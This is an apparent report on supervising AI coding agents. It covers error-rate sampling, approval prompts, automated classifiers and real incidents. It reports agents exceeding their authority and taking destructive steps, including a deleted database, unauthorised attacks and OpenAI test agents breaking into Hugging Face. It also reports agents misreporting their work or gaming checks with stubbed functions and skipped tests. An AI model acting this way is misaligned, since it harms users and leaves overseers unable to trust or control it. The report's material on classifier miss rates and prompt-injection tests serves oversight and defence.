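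After an update, the engineer can't simply add new clean results to the old 300. Rerunning 50 old tasks with known answers would help, but 50 clean results would only lower the upper bound on the error rate to 6%. Rerunning them would almost certainly reveal an increase to 10%, but if the update had raised the rate from 1% to 2%, the rerun would have about a one in three chance of finding no errors. For expensive changes she has to go back to reading closely for a while, even if everyone says the new model is better.

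### Capability is not reliability

Because a long record takes so much work to build, people may want to rely on published measurements instead. The best known is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. It doesn't describe how long the agent can run, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

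METR estimates that the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. This horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports that METR's 80% horizon for the same model was about 4 hours. An engineer who wants to stop checking the model's work needs to know how often it fails, and even on four-hour tasks it fails about one time in five.

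METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. If the two horizons were exactly 16 hours and 4 hours, the curve would give:

chance of success = 16 / (16 + hours the task takes an expert)

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two days might be 90% reliable only on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks that take about ten minutes.

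The ten-minute figure is a rough guess. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Ten minutes is within that range, so the true figure could be quite different, though it is surely far below 16 hours. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If so, the ratio between them will stay roughly the same as models improve.

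In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used the 50% horizon to argue that people give models less freedom than they can handle. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but hardly any turns in Claude Code lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic accepted that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a larger problem is that a 50% success rate is the wrong standard for work that nobody will check. If Opus 4.5 followed a formula of the same shape as Mythos Preview's, its 99% horizon would have been about three minutes. Users who kept most turns short may therefore have judged the model fairly well.

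Agents do worse in measurements from real work than in METR's. Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, but the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times as long as Naam's. Research at an AI company is probably harder than most of the engineer's bug fixes, so she can't get an error rate from Naam's figures either. But they are a good reason to measure agents on her own tasks.

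*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

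The work that most needs checking often takes the most effort to check, which is a problem for a supervisor who wants to save time. Agents are good at writing code that sorts a list, and a program can check that code. They are worse at writing research plans, which only an experienced person can judge.

### Staying within scope and reporting honestly

A correct result doesn't show whether the agent stayed within scope, which means doing only what the user has authorised and asking before going further. An agent may fix a bug correctly after copying a password it had no permission to use, and this would appear as a success in a record of working bug fixes.

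Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for failures of this kind. They found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. In 10.3% of them, the agent misreported what it did, in 7.5% it went beyond the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These are shares of complaints, not error rates, because the posts don't show how often agents did what people wanted.

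The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 types of failure. The failures they rated as more severe tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Getting round a security control was rated among the most severe, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. By contrast, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to a user despite the evidence.

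Only about half of the ratings came from people who had experienced the failure they were rating, so the correlation partly reflects what people fear. But people's experience may understate the problem, since they can't report failures they never noticed. If an engineer has never caught an agent exceeding its authority, it may be because she wouldn't have noticed.

Honest reports help her decide which changes to read. Suppose her agents mark 10 of the week's 200 changes as doubtful, and one of the two harmful changes is among them. The error rate in the marked changes is 10%, so reading one is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about $290. In the other 190 the rate is about 0.5%, so reading one is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $5,400. She could save many hours by skipping the changes that fall below these thresholds.

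If the agents hide their failures, the same sorting directs her away from the changes she needs to read. She can test for this by giving an agent a few tasks she knows are impossible, such as updating a file that doesn't exist, and seeing whether it reports that it failed. She can also compare its reports with the logs from some ordinary runs. One user in Mittal and colleagues' study had learned to review the code changes every time instead of trusting the agent's summary.

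OpenAI has held back a model over concerns about scope and honesty. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks and less prone to giving up too early, which the company calls "model laziness". However, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. In some tests, it also didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

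Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised steps. A persistent agent is easier to supervise than one that gives up at every locked file, but it is dangerous to leave alone if it always finds a way past the lock.

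The decision is good evidence that a model can become more capable yet less suitable for unsupervised work. It is weaker evidence about the models OpenAI does release. Jain's comments include no error rates, and a model that meets the company's standard may still exceed its authority at times.

The AI Security Institute's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra support that caution. In simulated cybersecurity work, the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and the setting invited attacks, so these rates don't apply to ordinary coding. But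 they suggest that telling an agent to "stay within scope" isn't enough, and that permissions should enforce the limits that matter.

The engineer should therefore keep a separate record of how often her agents exceed their instructions, including the harmless cases. If an agent edits files outside its task in one run out of 20, she has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 60 runs, but she might wait years for one of those edits to do serious damage.

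## What should replace constant watching?

A supervisor who stops watching every action needs less time-consuming ways to catch the mistakes that matter. Software can check each action before it runs, and a person can read the riskiest work in full and a random sample of the rest. Someone also has to test occasionally whether these checks would catch a serious mistake. Approving every action by hand can be less careful than this, because people who do it often stop reading what they approve.

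### Why approving every action fails

Researchers often quote the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Neither page states the number of prompts or the period covered. The figure may have risen because users grew less careful, because the requests improved, or because Anthropic counted differently. Both pages promote a feature that replaces the prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to make the prompts look bad.

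A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 1% of the engineer's 2,400 weekly requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 24 and approve 99%. A careless one might approve all 24 and refuse 72 harmless requests for trivial reasons. The careless reviewer's approval rate would be 97%, which would make them look stricter than the perfect one.

Users reject 3% of single requests and 39% of plans, and Anthropic suggests that this is because they examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, she will reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16) even if she examines each step no more closely than a single request.

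Plans do give the user more information, though. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it means agreeing to whatever the script contains.

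Seeing the effects of an agent's actions may help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of changes) were less likely to let through four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to stop risky actions.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A tool that treats each "yes" as a preference and stops asking could therefore be learning from approvals the user gave while tired or rushed.

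### Telling inattention from good requests

One approach is to follow the same reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people in the same projects didn't rise over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

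Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer problems. The study didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so its figures fit either explanation. The comments themselves don't help much in deciding between the two, because many are short. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which looked for signs of habituation in the wording of comments from the same dataset, found that half had 11 words or fewer.

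To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests were bad. A second person could carefully reread a sample of what the first one approved. Planting errors is quicker. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener reports them.

Anthropic had a research vendor try this on 1,053 paid testers doing coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

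The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding her company's database would probably do better. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. But even if real engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss almost half. These results are much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

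People can do better when there are fewer requests and they are easier to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action, each described in plain language, blocked about 60% of the seven. These weren't dangerous shell commands, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but 60% is still low for people who reviewed every action.

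The engineer can use planted errors to test how many she catches. Suppose a colleague slips one harmful change a week into the changes she reads, and an automatic block keeps it from going live. If she catches 14 of the first 20, her estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A team of five who pool their results would have 100 planted errors in the same 20 weeks, and 70 catches would narrow the range to about 60–79%.

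Planted errors should also help to keep her alert. If she reads 20 random changes a week and 1% are harmful, she will see a harmful one about every five weeks. Planting one error a week means she sees six times as many. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because catching an absurd change is little evidence that she would catch a subtle one.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose the engineer stops approving individual actions and reads 20 of the week's 200 changes, chosen at random. At 12 minutes each, this takes four hours instead of 40. If she catches every error in the changes she reads, each harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping. With two harmful changes a week, the chance that she catches at least one is:

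1 − 0.9² = 19%

Over four weeks, with eight harmful changes, her chance of catching at least one rises to 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. That chance is 44% if she catches only 70% of the harmful changes she reads, and 22% if she has grown complacent and catches 30%.

She has a 57% chance of catching at least one of the eight harmful changes in a month, but on average she stops only 0.8 of them and lets 7.2 go out. Reading a tenth of all changes prevents about a tenth of the harm at best.

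A random sample is more useful for noticing when harmful changes become more common. If they jump from two a week to ten, perhaps after a model update, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one in the first week and an 88% chance within two. She would need much longer to notice a rise from two to three.

The sample has to be random for this to work. An engineer who reads whatever looks interesting, or whatever her agents finish just before lunch, can't use what she finds to estimate the error rate in the changes she didn't read. She should also choose the sample after the agents have done the work, so that the choice can't influence how they do it.

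### Reading the riskiest changes first

To stop more of the harm, she has to know which changes to read. Suppose she ranks the week's 200 changes by risk, reads the top 20, and reads a random 18 of the other 180. This takes 7.6 hours. The gain depends on how many of the two harmful changes the ranking puts in the top 20. The figures below assume that she catches every error in the changes she reads.

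| Harmful changes in the top 20 | Caught a week: top 20 plus 18 at random | Caught a week: 38 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| One | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.38 |

If the ranking finds one of the two harmful changes, she catches nearly three times as many for the same effort. If the ranking is worthless, the top 20 will contain a harmful change about one week in five, and she will catch 0.38 a week on average, the same as with a purely random sample. A ranking hurts only if it is worse than chance, which could happen if agents take extra care with changes that look dangerous and make their mistakes elsewhere.

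By the break-even rule, the ranking should also count how much harm a mistake would do, so a script that deletes customer records belongs in the top 20 even if the agent almost always gets such scripts right.

She needs the 18 random changes to check the ranking. She reads only a tenth of the lower 180, so if one change a week in that group is harmful, she will find one about every ten weeks. She has to count each one she finds there as ten when she estimates the total. If she found ten harmful changes in the top 20 over ten weeks and one in the random sample, her best estimate would be 20 altogether, not 11. Without the random sample, she would see only the ten in the top 20 and conclude that her ranking had missed none.

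### When to check more, and when to check less

Factories have long had rules for changing how much they check. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests part of each batch of goods and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. For a batch of 500 parts, an inspector might test 50 and accept the batch if no more than one is faulty.

The best-known rules for switching between levels of checking come from MIL-STD-105, an American military standard, and remain with some changes in the international standard ISO 2859-1. The buyer begins with normal checks. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to tightened checks, which are harder to pass, and returns to normal only after five batches in a row pass. If batches keep failing, the buyer stops accepting any until the supplier has fixed the process.

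If ten batches in a row pass and production is steady, the original standard lets the buyer move to reduced checks, testing perhaps 20 parts instead of 50. A single failed batch ends the reduced checks. It makes sense that they take much longer to earn than to lose, because a supplier's quality can collapse faster than a buyer can confirm that it is good.

The engineer could treat each week's 180 lower-risk changes as a batch and normally read 18 of them. If any of those 18 is harmful, the batch fails. After ten clean weeks she reads nine a week, and after one failure she goes back to 18. If two out of five weekly batches fail, she reads, say, half of the changes and turns off auto-approve until she has found the cause.

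If one of the 180 changes each week is harmful, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it, so there is a 35% chance of ten clean samples in a row (0.9^10). She could easily qualify to check less while a harmful change went out nearly every week. If the number rises to five a week, there is a 68% chance that at least two of the next five weekly samples fail. The rules are therefore a good way to catch a large deterioration within a month or so, but not to confirm that the error rate is low.

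The main drawback of reduced checks is that she finds harmful changes later. With five harmful changes a week, she would find the first after about two and a half weeks on average if she reads 18 changes a week, and after about four and a half if she reads nine. This delay hardly matters for changes to the wording of help pages.

The factory rules need some changes for agents. The rules allow a certain share of faulty parts, which is reasonable for screws, but one harmful change to the billing code should be enough to tighten the checks on billing changes. Reduced checks should end when the agent gets a new model or new tools, as they would for a new production line. A buyer would normally return a failed batch or have it all inspected, and the engineer should likewise search the rest of the week's changes for the same fault.

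### Letting software approve actions

Samples and audits find most harmful changes after the agent has made them. Some coding tools now use a classifier, a program that sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block", to stop an action before it happens without waiting for a person. In August 2026, Anthropic began making Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has made a similar feature called Auto-review the default for new users.

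Auto mode doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also doesn't check edits inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent can't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision.

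The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it says no, the second stage reasons about the action at more length. It checks the action against more than 20 rules against things like destroying data or weakening security, then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) hasn't clearly authorised it to delete the copies on a shared server, so the classifier should block that. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool refers the decision to a person.

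Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. (With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

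Anthropic says auto mode may be worse than carefully approving every action by hand. Auto mode looks better if most people don't approve carefully. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, over six times as many as the testers did.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

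Other tests give very different miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the miss rate was 81%. Both tests were designed to be hard, so their results don't give the miss rate in ordinary work. The engineer would have to plant errors among her own agents' actions to find out what her classifier misses.

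Anthropic's strongest claim is that none of 720 attacks that hid instructions in material an agent reads succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says he would love to believe that the problem is solved, but he had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026. The 720 attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4% if all the attempts are independent, but about 4% if only the scenarios are. The attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest models even without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

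Cursor's classifier is itself a small agent that can open the relevant files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses or how many of its blocks are mistaken. Without those figures, the block rate has the same weakness as a 97% approval rate, because a classifier could block 4% of actions and still miss every dangerous one. Cursor has probably measured both error rates, since it built a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from its staff's sessions and added invented cases of serious harm.

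### What false alarms and misses cost

Suppose five of the 2,400 actions the engineer's agents take each week are dangerous, and Anthropic's rates apply to her work. The table compares the strict first stage alone with the full classifier.

| Each week | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 204 | 10 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
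| Share of blocks that were justified | 2% | 30% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the blocks are mistaken, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. If only one action a week were dangerous, about 8% of the blocks would be justified.

The second stage spares her 194 false alarms a week but lets through about one more dangerous action every two weeks. If each false alarm took a minute of her time, at $100 an hour, the saving would be worth about $320 a week, so the second stage would be worthwhile if those extra dangerous actions cost less than about $620 each on average. For agents that could delete customer records, she should use a much stricter classifier and accept the false alarms.

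False alarms usually take up less than a minute of her time, because the agent often finds another way without involving her. That strengthens the case for strictness, up to a point. With 200 false alarms a week, her agents would more often be blocked three times in a row, the limit at which they stop and wait for her.

Running a classifier also costs money, but the cost can be small if a cheap check covers everything and only suspicious cases get an expensive one. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of a different safeguard from 23% to about 1%. They recommend monitoring risky uses more heavily than safe ones, so an agent checking loan applications for compliance would be monitored more than one summarising meeting notes.

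### Blind spots that agent and reviewer share

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same things as the agent. This can happen when both are copies of the same model or have the same limited information. The effect of a command depends on the code it runs and the files it finds, so the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the command damaged a file the user needed. Without a reviewer, 72% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, and the figure ranged from 63% to 94% across five systems that judge from text. One of the five was Claude Code's auto mode, but it ran with another company's model as the classifier, so its result doesn't describe the product Anthropic sells.

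A stricter reviewer didn't solve the problem. A capable model that saw the whole conversation but had no information about effects reduced damage to 18%, but it also blocked 62% of the harmless tasks. It couldn't distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, so it could only block more of both.

The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, the system discards the changes. Damage fell to 8%, and the reviewer blocked only 1% of the harmless tasks. Showing the reviewer the effects helped more than making it more suspicious, but the reviewer still had to be capable. With a weaker model as the reviewer, a third of the harmful tasks ended in damage even when it could see the effects.

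The researchers also ran a system that showed the agent what its command had changed and left it to undo any damage. With that system, 35% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. The two systems differ in more than who does the judging, and Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper partly on tasks they had built themselves. But the result supports having something other than the agent judge the agent's work, preferably before the change becomes permanent. Discarding Caper's copy of the workspace can't undo a sent email, so the sealed copy has to keep commands from reaching the outside world.

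People and classifiers can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

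The engineer should therefore check her weekly sample against evidence that the classifier and the agent didn't have. She can run the changed program, compare this month's invoices with last month's, or ask the person who uses the report whether it still makes sense. She should also read the change before she looks at the agent's summary or the classifier's verdict, since either could lead her to the same mistake.

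### Someone still has to answer the alerts

An automated reviewer sends the hard cases to people. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. They cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that people who review these cases may need to know the subject well, as well as work quickly, to decide whether an agent's judgement about a bank's client was defensible or discriminatory.

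The number of reviewers a company needs depends mostly on how many blocks the agents can resolve themselves. With both stages of the classifier, the engineer's agents produce about 14 blocks a week, so a company with 500 such engineers would have 7,000 a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 29 full-time people. If the agents found a safe alternative in nine cases out of ten, the company would need three.

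Someone also has to be available while the agents are running. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unattended run that is blocked too many times waits until somebody opens the session and answers. This is safe, but a job started at six in the evening may stop ten minutes later and wait until morning.

Users can still approve actions they should reject, even when a system flags those actions. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and referred the others to the user. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but users approved 46% of them, compared with 40% among people who were asked about all 18 actions. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, although 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

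Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most users let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which it hadn't been asked to do but few would mind. Users still approved 40% of the other actions, which included reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan also let some people write "allow", "ask" or "never" rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer of the overreaching actions than people who had written no rules. But the few "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. The engineer would get fewer alerts, and find them easier to answer, if she decided beforehand what her agents may never do and kept "ask" for actions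 she can't judge until she sees them.

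## What has happened when people stopped following the details?

Engineers have given agents very large jobs and got good results. In the best-documented success, the supervisor stopped reading most of the code but watched the work closely for 11 days. The failures range from a deleted database to an intrusion at another company. People took from under two hours to more than a month to discover them.

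### A rewrite with a million checks

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and was tired of crashes and memory leaks that Rust would largely prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had copies of Claude translate all 535,000 lines into Rust.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them. The resulting change added just over a million lines. At two seconds a line, reading them all once would have taken him 560 hours, or 14 working weeks.

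Sumner could merge code he hadn't fully read because Bun already had a very thorough set of tests. Neither the old version nor the new one was written in TypeScript, but the tests were, so the same tests could run against both. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, which was sensible because agents have been known to skip tests they can't pass.

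Sumner also read the agents' output for most of the 11 days. He began with a three-hour discussion that produced a translation guide, then tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with each other's work, so he changed their instructions. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, and a status board would have shown the number of errors falling. He added a rule for the reviewing agents and let them deal with the stand-ins instead of repairing the code himself.

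Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do the work by hand. Both figures are his own estimates, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But the new version is in use. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

By 8 July, people had found 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves certain checks out of the finished program, and one of them contained a step that Bun needed. The feature that depended on that step worked in the developers' debugging version but failed for some users.

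Another regression is more worrying for a supervisor. The translated code contained a temporary number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. It cut the filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit. Anyone reading the code could have seen the comment, but no test covered the limit.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one. There may be more than 19, because the count includes only those found within eight weeks of the merge. The result is still impressive. The team had merged the code without putting it into a numbered release, so there was time to find faults before most users had it.

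This job was unusually easy to check because the old program defined the right answer in nearly every case and people had spent years writing tests for it. An engineer who asks her agents for a new feature has no old program to compare it with and no existing tests for it.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) delegated work that no test can check. They gave each of two agents six days to answer the central question of a different unpublished paper submitted to a leading AI conference. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus rented processors for its experiments. The human team patched one software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts, but otherwise left the agents alone. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

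The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other objected that, after trying a few signals that failed, the agent had concluded that no such signal could work.

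In one run, the trouble began on the first day, when the agent settled on a method after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration. A supervisor who waited for the finished paper would not have learned this until almost six days later. Although the agent could run unattended for six days, its neglect time was perhaps five hours.

A copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, gave plenty of warning. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. A supervisor who read the first of those reviews might have made them start again. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the automated reviewer would have recognised a good one.

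Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were very low, and Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one project with an OpenAI model and different software.

These failures did relatively little damage. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, and the researchers found no sign that either had hidden or misrepresented its results. At the original deadline, both agents reported that their own reviews still gave a "Weak Reject". A supervisor would have lost a week but would have known that the paper wasn't ready.

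### A deleted database, an outage and a leak

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

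Lemkin talked with the agent almost every day, so he probably found out about the deletion within hours. But the only information he could easily check was the agent's own account, and if he had believed its false report about recovery, that could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. His ban on changes was also only an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from those that developers experiment on.

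An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 involved the company's own coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report that engineers let the agent make changes by itself, and that the system was down for 13 hours. According to that report, the agent had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve its changes.

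Amazon disputes much of this. It blames a person who set the access controls wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the outage, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. If the agent did delete a live system, it could do so only because someone had given it too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted it too, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system in order to repair it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thinks a second person would help. Neither account includes how long it took anyone to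 notice the problem. The system was down for 13 hours, but someone presumably noticed well before the end.

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal documents. The agent only gave advice, but the advice was wrong. Another employee followed it, and for almost two hours people at the company could see sensitive data they weren't authorised to see.

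Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson told the press that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The spokesperson also said in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the incident.

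That is true, but it makes the case a more useful warning. The engineer should have been able to read the answer before anyone else did, and the agent removed that check by posting it. The only check left was the judgement of a person who had asked the question because they didn't know the answer. An agent that can't touch any important system can still do damage if people follow its advice without checking it.

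### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious case began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had agents attempt difficult cybersecurity exercises to judge how dangerous its models were. It relied mainly on isolation, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and, in most runs, away from each other. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products, and it didn't run its software for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests.

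Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the exercises. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

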